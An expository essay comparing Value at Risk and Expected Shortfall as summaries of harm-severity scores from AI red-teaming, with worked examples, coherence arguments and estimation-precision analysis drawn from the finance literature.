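# Expected Shortfall and Value at Risk as summaries of severe AI harms measured by red-teaming

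## Red-team severity data and the measures that summarise it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what harmful behaviour it can produce. The attackers may be people, other AI models, or both. Someone then grades each output for how harmful it is, and a large exercise yields hundreds or thousands of grades, most of them mild and a few severe. Value at Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES) are statistics from banking that each summarise the most severe grades in a single number. VaR is the severity that only a small, stated share of outputs exceeds. ES is the average severity of the outputs in that worst share. The two measures can rank a pair of systems differently for safety, so a developer deciding on a release or a regulator setting a limit needs to know what each one measures.

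### From a test run to a severity score

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the parts of a test run. A tester starts with a harmful request P and usually transforms it, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the text. The target system L returns a response R = L(P), which also depends on settings such as the temperature (how random the output is). A judge J then compares the response with the request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or a second language model. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that receive a 1.

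Many judges give a finer grade before anyone turns it into a yes or a no. Microsoft documents a scale from 0 to 7 for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, with a written definition for each band. Anthropic's testing tool, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe, generates scenarios for a behaviour that the researcher specifies, plays them out against the target model, and has a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. StrongREJECT, a widely used set of scoring instructions for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse), works by formula. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), rates its specificity s and its convincingness c from 1 to 5, and computes

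$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0 and a fully specific, fully convincing answer scores 1, whether the request concerned petty fraud or a nerve agent. The score z therefore measures the quality of the help more than the size of the harm.

A severity score is the number a judge gives to how harmful one run was, in points on a rubric or in units of loss. The choice of judge can matter more than anything done to the scores afterwards. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4. The counts differed partly because 31 of 50 final responses from one model only translated the request back into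 English. Summarising the tail cannot correct scores like those from the refusal-phrase judge.

### What the mean and the success rate conceal

The severity distribution describes how often each score occurs when the inputs come from a stated population, called the reference distribution. Whether red-team inputs represent any such population is a serious question, but we assume for now that they do and consider two models with 1,000 runs each.

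Suppose model A has 940 scores of 0 and 60 of 10, while model B has 960 scores of 0, 30 of 10 and 10 of 100. Suppose too that a score of 100 is ten times as bad as a score of 10.

Model A's scores add up to 600, which gives a mean of 0.6. Model B's add up to 300 + 1,000 = 1,300, a mean of 1.3. The mean ranks model A as safer but doesn't show why, because frequent mild failures can produce the same mean as rare severe ones. For example, a third model with 870 scores of 0 and 130 of 10 would also have a mean of 1.3, with no run scoring near 100.

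The attack success rate is a worse summary, and which model it favours can depend on the threshold for success. If any score above 0 counts as a success, the rate is 6% for model A and 4% for model B, so model B looks safer. If only scores above 10 count, the rates are 0% and 1%, so model A looks safer. In both cases the rate is an exceedance probability, the probability that severity is above a fixed threshold, and it does not measure how far above the threshold a run scores.

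Results on graded scales are mostly reduced to a failure rate as well. Microsoft's headline figure is a "defect rate", the percentage of test instances that score above a threshold, which is 3 by default. On the violence scale, a response that blames victims (4 or 5) therefore counts the same as one that promotes a terrorist organisation (6 or 7). Gupta and colleagues report an "elicitation rate", the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, though their tool can also report the average score. Nguyen and colleagues object that the success rate combines compliance, severity and the attacker's effort in one number, and they would prefer to see each reported separately. Their objection partly applies to VaR and ES, which use the full severity score but contain no information about effort.

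*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) reports real data in which the mean and the tail rank two models differently, though the data come from a fixed set of test prompts rather than from adversarial attacks. Eleven models answered 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models graded every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and the grades were combined into one open-ended risk score per answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same mean score, 0.463 and 0.449, but over the worst 5% of prompts Claude's average was slightly higher, at 3.78 compared with 3.50.

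This is weaker support than the argument needs. The mean and the tail average rank the eleven models identically, except that those two swap places. The gap between the two is about 8%, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that their data cannot separate some neighbouring models. The arithmetic of model B shows that the mean can conceal a bad tail, but in this data set it mostly didn't.

### Value at Risk

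When the scores are sorted from mildest to worst, the 95% quantile is the score reached after counting through 95% of the runs. The level p is the share of runs outside the tail, so at level 95% the tail is the worst 5%. The tail count k is the number of runs in the tail, about n(1−p) for n runs. With 1,000 runs, k is 50 at level 95% and 10 at level 99%. At level 95%, k is 45 for the 901 prompts of *SHARP* and 5 for a suite of 100 transcripts, the size Gupta and colleagues used for their published benchmarks.

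VaR at level p is the quantile at p. Write S for the severity score of a run. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p = \min\{\,s : P(S \le s) \ge p\,\},$$

the smallest severity that at least a share p of runs do not exceed. The attack success rate fixes a severity and reports a share of runs. VaR fixes the share and reports a severity.

For model A, 94% of runs score 0, which is less than 95%, so VaR at 95% is the next score up, 10. For model B, 96% of runs score 0, so VaR at 95% is 0. VaR at 99% is still 10 for model A and is also 10 for model B, because exactly 990 of model B's runs score 10 or less.

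Model B's VaR at 99% would rise from 10 to 100 if one more run scored 100 instead of 10. It also depends on the quantile convention. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes a lower and an upper quantile for cases where a range of values splits the distribution at the required share. For model B at 99%, the lower quantile is 10 and the upper is 100. The definition above uses the lower one, but an analyst who takes the tenth-worst run, as is natural with a tail count of 10, will report 100.

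### Expected Shortfall

In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain that VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, while ES is the expected loss in those cases. They think it is more natural to ask about the expected loss. To estimate ES from a sample, they sort the scores, take the worst k, and average them.

At level 95%, k is 50. Model A's worst 50 runs all score 10, so its ES is 10. Model B's worst 50 consist of 10 runs at 100, 30 at 10 and 10 at 0, which add up to 1,300, so its ES is 1,300/50 = 26. At level 99%, k is 10. Model A's ES is again 10, while model B's ten worst runs all score 100, so its ES is 100.

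| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Share of runs above 0 | 6% | 4% |
| VaR at 95% | 10 | 0 |
| ES at 95% | 10 | 26 |
| VaR at 99% | 10 | 10 |
| ES at 99% | 10 | 100 |

Model B is safer than model A by VaR at 95%, but less safe by ES at the same level. At 99%, the two models have the same VaR, but their ES differs by a factor of ten.

For a full distribution, as opposed to a sample, the definition is

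$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du.$$

ES is therefore the average of VaR over every level above p. Model B's VaR is 0 for levels up to 96%, 10 from there to 99%, and 100 beyond. Between 95% and 100% the integral is 0.01 × 0 + 0.03 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.3, and dividing by 0.05 gives 26 again. Two facts follow directly. ES is never lower than VaR at the same level, since it averages VaR at that level and worse. And at p = 0, where the tail is the whole distribution, ES is simply the mean. (Spectral risk measures generalise the formula by giving some levels more weight than others.)

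ES goes by several other names. The most common is Conditional Value at Risk, or CVaR, which Acerbi and Tasche show to be the same quantity; *SHARP* uses this name. Average VaR is another. So is tail VaR, though some authors use that term for a slightly different quantity, the average score of all runs at or above VaR:

$$E[\,S \mid S \ge \mathrm{VaR}_p\,].$$

If scores vary continuously, the two quantities are equal. If many runs share the same score, they can differ greatly. Red-team scores tie very often because the StrongREJECT formula allows only nine values and Microsoft's scale only eight. At the 95% level, model B's VaR is 0. All 1,000 of its runs score 0 or more, so the "tail" average covers every run and equals 1.3. Model A's tail average is 10. An analyst using this average would conclude that model B is much safer, purely because of how the average treats ties.

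Abhishek and colleagues define their tail measure in just this way. Their combined risk score can take many distinct values, so the slip probably costs them little, but anyone who copies the formula onto a coarse rubric should expect trouble. Acerbi and Tasche give a version that holds in all cases. With severity as a positive number, it reads

$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{1}{1-p}\Big(E\big[S\,\mathbf{1}_{\{S \ge \mathrm{VaR}_p\}}\big] - \mathrm{VaR}_p\big(P[S \ge \mathrm{VaR}_p] - (1-p)\big)\Big).$$

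The indicator **1** equals 1 for runs at or above VaR and 0 for the rest. The subtracted term removes the tied runs that do not fit into the tail. For model B at 99%, 4% of runs score at least 10, which is 3 percentage points more than the 1% tail can hold. The first term is 1.3 and the correction is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. Dividing the remaining 1.0 by 0.01 gives 100, as before. Sorting the runs and averaging the worst k makes the correction unnecessary.

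In October 1994, J.P. Morgan published its in-house method for measuring financial risk (*Return to RiskMetrics*, 2001). Rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, required banks that used their own models to compute VaR daily at the 99th percentile (*Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks*, 1996). After the 2007–08 financial crisis, the Committee moved from VaR to ES to capture "tail risk" (Basel Committee, 2016), and its *Internal models approach* now sets the level for ES at 97.5%.

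### Two questions about a tail figure

The figures in the table are exact for the 2,000 runs they describe, but a developer wants to know about the model, and the runs are only a sample of what it can do. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that an observed attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, and that the underlying probabilities are what is worth comparing. VaR and ES likewise each have a true value in the severity distribution and an estimate from the runs.

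The question of which measure is better can mean two things. One is which estimate is likely to be closer to its true value. Suppose that model B's true probabilities match its sample, and a red team draws another 1,000 runs. VaR at 95% would be 0 again in roughly 19 out of 20 repeats. ES would vary more, because it depends heavily on the few runs with severity 100. A repeat could easily have 6 or 14 of these runs, and if the number with severity 10 stayed at 30, ES at 95% would be 18 or 34 instead of 26.

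The other meaning concerns usefulness, or which measure should guide the decision if both true values were known. More runs would bring the estimates closer to 0 and 26, but would not help the developer decide whether to treat model B's tail severity as 0 or 26.

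## What each measure takes into account and what it leaves out

Treating model B's tail severity as 26 means choosing ES over VaR. The usual argument for this choice has three premises: VaR does not depend on how severe the worst runs are, a measure of risk ought to be "coherent" and VaR is not, and ES matches the preferences of risk-averse people in more cases than VaR does. All three premises concern the true severity distribution, so they do not account for sampling error, which is often larger for ES.

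### Severity beyond the quantile

In *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk under Market Stress*, Yamai and Yoshiba compare two portfolios with 99% VaRs of 10 million and 15 million. VaR ranks the second as riskier, which is plainly wrong if the first could lose 1 trillion and the second at most 16 million. Yamai and Yoshiba say that a measure has "tail risk" when it misranks portfolios in this way, by understating the risk of those that can suffer very large losses.

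Two models can also have the same VaR but very different worst cases, as models A and B do at 99%. *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2002), a Japanese survey, describes a portfolio that makes a profit 98% of the time and otherwise loses 20 (with probability 0.9%), 30 (0.2%) or 100 (0.9%). The loss of 100 is slightly too rare to fill the worst 1% of outcomes, so VaR at 99% is 30. If the largest loss were 1,000 instead of 100, VaR would still be 30, but ES would rise from 93 to 903.

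Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, accept that ES is better at capturing the tail in theory but doubt that this matters in practice. When losses have heavy tails, they argue, ES is just a multiple of VaR, so an analyst might as well estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant. They have in mind a power-law tail, where the probability of exceeding a severity s falls in proportion to $s^{-\alpha}$. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. VaR at level u is then $c(1-u)^{-1/\alpha}$ for some constant c, and averaging it over all levels above p gives, for α above 1,

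$$\mathrm{ES}_p=\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 c\,(1-u)^{-1/\alpha}\,du=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_p.$$

When the tail index α is 3, ES is 1.5 times VaR at every level in the tail. Danielsson and Zhou estimate an average α of 3.31 for a large set of US stocks, which implies a multiple of 1.43. Their estimates for individual stocks run from 1.71 to 5.78, so the multiple runs from 2.41 down to 1.21. An analyst therefore needs a fairly accurate tail index to convert VaR into ES, especially when the tail is heavy, since the multiple rises to 11 at α = 1.1.

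Estimating ES as a fixed multiple of VaR also assumes that the whole tail has one shape, but harms with separate causes may have tails of different shapes. Suppose that a chatbot's ordinary failures, such as insults and half-useful answers to forbidden questions, have a power-law tail with α = 3 and a VaR of 20 at the 99% level. ES is then 30, or 1.5 times VaR. Suppose also that an unrelated fault occurs in one run in 2,000 and has a severity of 10,000. VaR rises only to 20.3, because the fault makes up a twentieth of the worst 1% of runs. ES rises to about 529, of which the fault contributes 0.0005 × 10,000 / 0.01 = 500. Multiplying the new VaR by 1.5 would put ES at only 30.5.

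These numbers are invented, and how often AI harms look like this is an empirical question. Still, there is no obvious reason for the severity of a model's insults to follow the same distribution as the severity of its help with a pathogen. Stock returns are a poor guide here because a stock's large and small losses come from the same trading.

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, propose a different remedy, the median shortfall, which is the median severity in the tail rather than the average. At the 95% level, the median of the worst 5% is VaR at 97.5%. For model B that is 10, and it would still be 10 if the ten runs at 100 scored 10,000 instead. The median shortfall uses a more extreme quantile than VaR at the same level, but it still does not depend on how severe the outcomes beyond that quantile are.

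### Adding harms together

Artzner and co-authors (1999) proposed four conditions that a "coherent" measure of risk must meet. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) restates them for financial returns. Applied to harm, monotonicity means that if one system does at least as much harm as another in every circumstance, its risk figure must be at least as high. Translation invariance means that adding a fixed amount of harm to every outcome must raise the figure by that amount. Homogeneity means that doubling every harm must double the figure. Subadditivity means that the figure for two sources of harm together must not exceed the sum of their separate figures.

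VaR meets every condition for coherence except subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche consider this failure so serious that they do not call an incoherent measure a risk measure.

The VaR of a combination can exceed the sum of its parts' VaRs, as GlobalCapital's *VaR vs. Expected Tail Loss* shows with a pair of options. Suppose a company runs a chatbot and a coding agent, which fail independently, and each has a 4% chance in any month of a failure with severity 100. Each alone has a 96% chance of causing no harm, so its VaR at 95% is 0. Together they have a 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% chance of causing no harm, which is below 95%, so their combined VaR is 100.

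| | VaR at 95% | ES at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0 | 80 |
| Sum of the two separate figures | 0 | 160 |
| Both components, failing independently | 100 | 103.2 |
| Both components, always failing together | 0 | 160 |

The ES for one component is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80, so the separate values for two components add up to 160. For the independent pair, the worst 5% of months consists of the 0.16% in which both fail, with severity 200, and another 4.84% in which only one fails, with severity 100. The pair's ES is the average severity over those months, 103.2, which is well below 160.

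A regulator who approves each component because its VaR is 0 has therefore approved a pair with a VaR of 100. In the last row, the components share a fault and always fail together, so there is a 4% chance of harm 200 and no harm otherwise. VaR at 95% is then 0 again, which makes this pair look safer than one whose components fail independently.

The same thing can happen with very many components. Yamai and Yoshiba give a formula for the share of a large bond portfolio that defaults when one common factor Y, with a standard normal distribution, affects every bond:

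$$C=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\rho Y}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right).$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, s is the normal quantile that matches the default rate, and ρ sets how strongly the common factor drives each bond. With a default rate of 1%, raising ρ from 0.7 to 0.9 makes joint defaults more likely but lowers VaR at 95% from 5.0% of the portfolio to 2.6%. ES rises from about 12% to about 19%. If the bonds were thousands of deployments of one AI model, a high ρ would correspond to a jailbreak that works on nearly all of them.

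ES is always subadditive, meaning that the ES of the combined harm never exceeds the sum of the components' ES. In a sample of n months, the chatbot's total harm over the k months with the highest combined harm cannot exceed its total over its own worst k months, and the same holds for the coding agent. Adding these two bounds and dividing by k gives the result for the sample. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) proves the general case.

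Artzner and co-authors defended subadditivity on the grounds that a merger does not create extra risk. A regulator has a more practical reason to require it of a measure of AI harm. If the regulator limits the ES of each of ten deployments, the ES of their total harm cannot exceed the sum of the ten limits, however their failures depend on each other. VaR limits do not guarantee this. For example, ten independent deployments like the chatbot each have a VaR of 0, but their total has a VaR of 200.

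Daníelsson and colleagues report that other writers think it bad practice to require subadditivity for every kind of risk, because dependence can make the whole riskier than its parts. For example, a trader who has cornered a market may be unable to sell without crashing the price. An AI counterpart would be two deployments that each reveal half of a dangerous procedure. In both cases, though, the combined harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms, and subadditivity only concerns harms that add. It is a reasonable condition for money lost or people injured across deployments. Where harms interact, someone has to score the combination directly, whichever measure they use afterwards.

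Kou and Peng instead object that under a subadditive measure, banks have an incentive to merge and may become too big to fail. This objection concerns what regulation encourages, and it doesn't make VaR a better description of the harm.

A more technical defence of VaR is that it rarely violates subadditivity at the extreme levels that matter most. Danielsson and Zhou cite a theorem that VaR is coherent if the second moment of returns is finite, which for a power-law tail means roughly α above 2. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* gives a looser condition. For two assets with jointly power-law tails and α above 1, VaR is subadditive at sufficiently extreme levels, provided the assets are not simply proportional to each other in the extremes.

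Two independent harms show why the threshold is 1. Far out in the tail, their total exceeds a severity s about twice as often as either harm alone, because either one can be large enough to push the total past s. With a power-law tail, this makes the VaR of the total about $2^{1/\alpha}$ times the VaR of one harm. Subadditivity allows a multiple of at most 2, so it fails when α is below 1. The multiple is 1.26 at α = 3 and 4 at α = 0.5. Daníelsson and colleagues also simulated pairs of assets at the 95% and 99% levels and found frequent violations at α = 1, but almost none when α was higher. They put α between 3 and 5 for most financial assets, so the problem is minor for a bank.

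I would not extend that reassurance to red-team scores. The theorem requires a power-law tail, which scores on a rubric from 0 to 7 cannot have because the rubric has a maximum.

The exceptions that Daníelsson and colleagues list also closely resemble AI harms. They are assets that hardly move most of the time but occasionally jump, such as a pegged currency or a risky bond. In one example, two assets each have normally distributed returns plus a 0.9% chance of losing a further 10. Each has a 99% VaR of 3.1, but together they have a 99% VaR of 9.8.

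VaR can still violate subadditivity at a more extreme level. At 99%, the chatbot and the coding agent cause no violation, but two components that each fail 0.8% of the time do, because the chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, above the 1% cutoff. *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity* (Danielsson, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2013) finds that VaR estimated directly from past data can also violate subadditivity when the true VaR does not, because a finite sample is coarse.

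### Agreement with risk-averse preferences

If one model is safer than another on almost any view of harm, a good measure should rank it as safer. Stochastic dominance makes this precise. A model is safer in the first-order sense if its severity is no more likely than the other model's to exceed any given threshold, or equivalently, if its VaR is no higher at any level. Everyone who prefers less harm to more will then choose it.

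Few pairs of models pass such a strict test. Second-order dominance asks for less. Model X is safer than model Y in this sense if, for every threshold t,

$$\int_t^\infty P(S_X>s)\,ds\;\le\;\int_t^\infty P(S_Y>s)\,ds.$$

Each integral is the average amount by which severity exceeds t, counting runs below t as zero. The condition holds exactly when every risk-averse person would choose X. A risk-averse person minds each extra unit of harm at least as much as the one before. *Consistent Measures of Risk* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2008) shows that the condition is also equivalent to X's ES being no higher at any level.

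In the earlier table, model A's average excess over a threshold t is never higher than model B's. For thresholds between 0 and 10, it is 0.6 − 0.06t for model A and 1.3 − 0.04t for model B. Above 10, it is zero for model A and never negative for model B. Every risk-averse person would therefore choose model A, provided that a score of 100 really is ten times as bad as a score of 10. ES does not rank model B as safer at any level, but VaR does at levels from just above 94% up to 96%, including the commonly used 95%.

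Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk (2)*, use stochastic dominance to ask when each measure leads to the choice that a risk-averse person maximising expected utility would make, and when it is free of tail risk. They conclude that ES passes both tests under more lenient conditions. For ES, they require only that second-order dominance can rank the options. For VaR, they require either first-order dominance or losses with an elliptical distribution, a symmetric family that includes the normal. Red-team scores are far from elliptical, because most runs score zero and a few score far above it.

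A calculation in their Japanese survey shows how optimising against a VaR limit can go wrong. A risk-averse investor divides 100 among a diversified portfolio of 100 bonds, two single bonds and a safe asset. One of the single bonds has a 4% chance of default, which would leave the investor with only a tenth of the money put into it.

| | No limit | VaR limit | ES limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the bond with a 4% default risk | 7.4% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
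| VaR at 95% | 3.35 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| ES at 95% | 5.26 | 14.35 | 3.50 |

Under the VaR limit, the investor puts nearly three times as much into the risky single bond, because a default with a probability of 4% falls outside the 95% quantile. VaR falls while ES almost triples. A developer who adjusts a model until it meets a 95% VaR limit could unintentionally do the same by removing common mild failures while adding severe ones that occur in fewer than 5% of runs.

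ES has this advantage only when it is properly defined. A simple average of all scores at or above VaR mishandles ties and can contradict even first-order dominance. Suppose a model scores 0 in 94% of runs, 1 in 3% and 10 in 3%. VaR at 95% is 1, and the average at or above it is 5.5. If the model gets worse, so that 44 percentage points of the zeros become ones, VaR is still 1 but the average falls to 1.54, as if the model had become safer. ES, the average over the worst 5% of runs, is 6.4 in both cases.

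ES leaves out how severity is spread within the tail. Yamai and Yoshiba construct two portfolios with the same expected payoff. One loses 47.05 in its worst 1% of cases. The other loses 7.05 with probability 0.457% and 77.05 with probability 0.543%. At 99%, ES is 47.05 for the first and 45.05 for the second, so the portfolio that can lose three quarters of its value appears slightly safer. The ranking reverses at 99.5%, where ES is 47.05 for the first and 77.05 for the second. Second-order dominance cannot rank this pair, and risk-averse people could reasonably disagree about which is better.

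## How precisely each can be estimated from the same sample

ES depends on the severity of the runs beyond VaR, and a sample contains few of those. Danielsson and Zhou point out that ES could be less precise than VaR because an analyst has to locate VaR before averaging the scores beyond it, so an error in VaR could carry over into ES. They add that ES could also be more precise, because an average of several scores usually varies less than any one of them. Which effect is larger depends on the shape of the tail. ES can be more precise when severity has a maximum, while VaR is more precise, often much more, when the tail is heavy.

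### The two estimators and their variances

As before, the average of the worst k scores estimates ES, and the next-worst score estimates VaR. With 1,000 runs at the 99% level, the ES estimate is the average of the ten worst scores and the VaR estimate is the eleventh-worst score. The formulas below assume that the runs are independent draws from the reference distribution.

In a large sample, the variance of the VaR estimate is approximately

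$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_p\big)\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,f(q)^2}.$$

Here q is the true VaR and f(q) is the probability density of severity at q, which measures how closely scores cluster there. The share of runs that score above q has a variance of p(1−p)/n across samples, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Dividing by the squared density converts this variance in the share into a variance in severity. Where scores are sparse, neighbouring scores may be far apart, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in VaR.

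The error can also be expressed as a probability. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that, with 1,000 observations, an estimate of VaR at 99% can fall within the usual 95% margin of error and still be so low that 1.62% of outcomes exceed it, when only 1% should. This figure is 1% × (1 + 1.96/√10), where 10 is the number of observations expected in the tail, so it is the same for any heavy-tailed distribution.

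For ES, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_p\big)\approx\frac{V+p\,m^2}{n(1-p)}.$$

Among the runs that score above q, m is the average excess over q and V is the variance of that excess. The ES estimate is approximately q plus 1/k times the total excess over q. The worst k runs may not be exactly the runs above q, but the runs that make the difference score close to q and hardly change the total. The total excess varies partly because the individual excesses differ in size, which contributes kV to its variance. It also varies because the number of runs above q varies around k, with variance np(1−p), or kp. Each extra run adds about m to the total, so this contributes kpm². Dividing the sum of the two contributions by k² gives the formula.

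For example, suppose severity has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, and a red team makes 1,000 runs. VaR at 99% is 10 × ln 100 = 46.1, and the density there is 0.001, so the standard error of VaR is √(0.0099 / (1,000 × 0.001²)) = 3.1. The excess of an exponential variable over any threshold has the same distribution as the variable itself, so the mean excess m is 10, its variance V is 100, and ES is 46.1 + 10 = 56.1. The standard error of ES is √((100 + 99)/10) = 4.5, which means the ES estimate has about twice the variance of the VaR estimate.

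The same reasoning puts a standard error of about 6.4 on model B's ES of 26 at the 95% level. The VaR formula does not apply to model B at all, because its scores take only three values and so have no density. (Coarse rubrics raise the same difficulty.)

### How the order depends on the tail

Above a high threshold, the excesses of most common continuous distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which

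$$P(\text{excess}>x)=\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ sets the units, and the shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. When ξ is negative, severity has a maximum of q + σ/|ξ|.

This distribution has a density of 1/σ at zero excess. Only a share 1−p of all runs are in the tail, so f(q) is (1−p)/σ and the variance of VaR is pσ²/k. The mean excess is m = σ/(1−ξ), and the variance of the excess is V = σ²/((1−ξ)²(1−2ξ)). Substituting these into the formula for ES and dividing by the variance of VaR gives, as p approaches 1,

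$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_p)}\;\to\;\frac{1}{(1-\xi)^2}\Big(\frac{1}{1-2\xi}+1\Big)=\frac{2}{(1-2\xi)(1-\xi)}.$$

Neither the scale of the harms nor the number of runs affects how precise the Expected Shortfall estimate is relative to the Value at Risk estimate. More runs make both estimates more precise by the same factor.

| Tail | Shape ξ | Variance of ES ÷ variance of VaR |
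|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1 | 0.33 |
| Break-even | −0.28 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0 | 2 |
| Power law, α = 4 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | 0.40 | 16.7 |
| Power law, α = 2.1 | 0.48 | 80 |

In the uniform case, the tail scores are spread evenly between VaR and a maximum, and ES is halfway between the two. If a sample contains too few tail runs, the VaR estimate is too low, and the ES estimate is too low by half as much. Averaging the tail scores adds some error, but the total variance of the ES estimate is still only a third of VaR's.

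The ratio equals 1 when (1−2ξ)(1−ξ) = 2, which gives ξ = (3−√17)/4, or about −0.28. At that shape, the maximum severity is about 4.6 times as far above VaR as ES is. This gives a rough test for a finely graded scale with a top score. If VaR is 6, ES is 7.5 and the scale ends at 10, the multiple is 4/1.5 = 2.7, which is below 4.6, so ES can be estimated more precisely. If the top of the scale is far above anything the model usually does, VaR can be estimated more precisely.

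For heavy tails, the ratio rises without limit as ξ approaches 1/2, because V does. A few very large scores then dominate the average, and whether a sample contains one is largely luck. At ξ = 1/2 and above, the variance of the ES estimate is infinite. The variance of the VaR estimate stays finite because it depends only on the density of scores near q.

### Error as a share of the measure

These ratios compare errors in units of severity. But ES is larger than VaR, so an equal error matters less for it. *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (Dowd and Cotter, 2007) therefore divides each standard error by the size of the measure before comparing.

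With a power-law tail, ES is α/(α−1) times VaR, and the scale σ is VaR divided by α. The relative variance of VaR is then 1/(kα²). The ratio in the table needs to be multiplied by the square of VaR/ES, which is (1−ξ)², and it becomes

$$\frac{2(1-\xi)}{1-2\xi}=\frac{2(\alpha-1)}{\alpha-2}.$$

Danielsson and Zhou derive the same expression from extreme value theory. It equals 4 at α = 3 and 6 at α = 2.5, and it never falls below 2 for a power law.

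There is a simple reason why ES cannot win here. The ES estimate equals the VaR estimate times the average multiple by which the worst k scores exceed it. Under an exact power law the two factors are independent, so their relative variances approximately add:

$$\frac{1}{k\alpha^2}+\frac{1}{k\,\alpha(\alpha-2)}=\frac{2(\alpha-1)}{k\,\alpha^2(\alpha-2)}.$$

The first term is the full relative variance of VaR, and the second adds to it. For heavy tails, the error in VaR therefore carries over into ES, and averaging does not offset it.

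Since variance falls in proportion to 1/n, ES at α = 3 needs four times as many runs as VaR to reach the same relative precision. Yamai and Yoshiba also found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for equal accuracy, first in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (2002) and again in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (2005). The difference in sample size depends on the tail. For a normal distribution at the 99% level, the variance formulas give relative standard errors of 1.60/√n for VaR and 1.72/√n for ES, so ES needs 15% more runs to match VaR's relative precision.

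Drapeau and Tadese (2020), in *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall*, reach the opposite conclusion, that VaR needs the larger sample for heavy tails at extreme levels. They calculate how many observations would be enough using concentration inequalities, which give an upper bound on the probability that an estimate misses the true value by more than a chosen amount. As p approaches 1, the number grows in proportion to 1/(1−p)² for ES and faster for VaR.

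I don't think this overturns the result above, because a sample size that a bound shows to be sufficient can be far larger than necessary, and the excess can differ between the two measures. The variance formulas give the actual error in large samples. For a fixed absolute error and a power-law tail, they imply that both sample sizes grow in proportion to $(1-p)^{-(1+2/\alpha)}$, which is slower than 1/(1−p)² when α is above 2. ES still needs a larger sample than VaR, by the factor in the table.

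### Simulated losses

The formulas hold for large samples, but a tail of three or ten runs is small. Danielsson and Zhou therefore simulated 20 million samples for each setting, drawing losses from Student-t distributions, whose tail index equals their degrees of freedom. They estimated both measures from each sample and divided each estimate by the true value, so a perfect estimate gives a ratio of 1. The table shows their results at the 99% level. It lists their "4 years" as 1,000 observations because they count 250 days as a year.

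| Observations | α | VaR: standard error | VaR: 99% interval | ES: standard error | ES: 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 3.42 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.72 to 1.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 to 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.74 to 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.59 to 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.82 to 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.75 to 1.40 |
| 12,500 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.84 to 1.31 |

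ES is less precise than VaR in every row. With 300 observations and α = 2.5, an ES estimate may be less than half the true value or more than three times it. The intervals are also asymmetric because most small samples lack the rare extreme losses and give estimates that are somewhat too low, while a few contain one and give estimates that are much too high. A standard error alone doesn't show this asymmetry, so Danielsson and Zhou recommend reporting the interval.

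The large-sample formula for ES is surprisingly accurate. At α = 2.5, it predicts relative standard errors of 0.57 for 300 observations and 0.31 for 1,000, compared with 0.56 and 0.31 in simulation. The formula for VaR underestimates the error, predicting 0.23 and 0.13 when the simulated values are 0.33 and 0.15.

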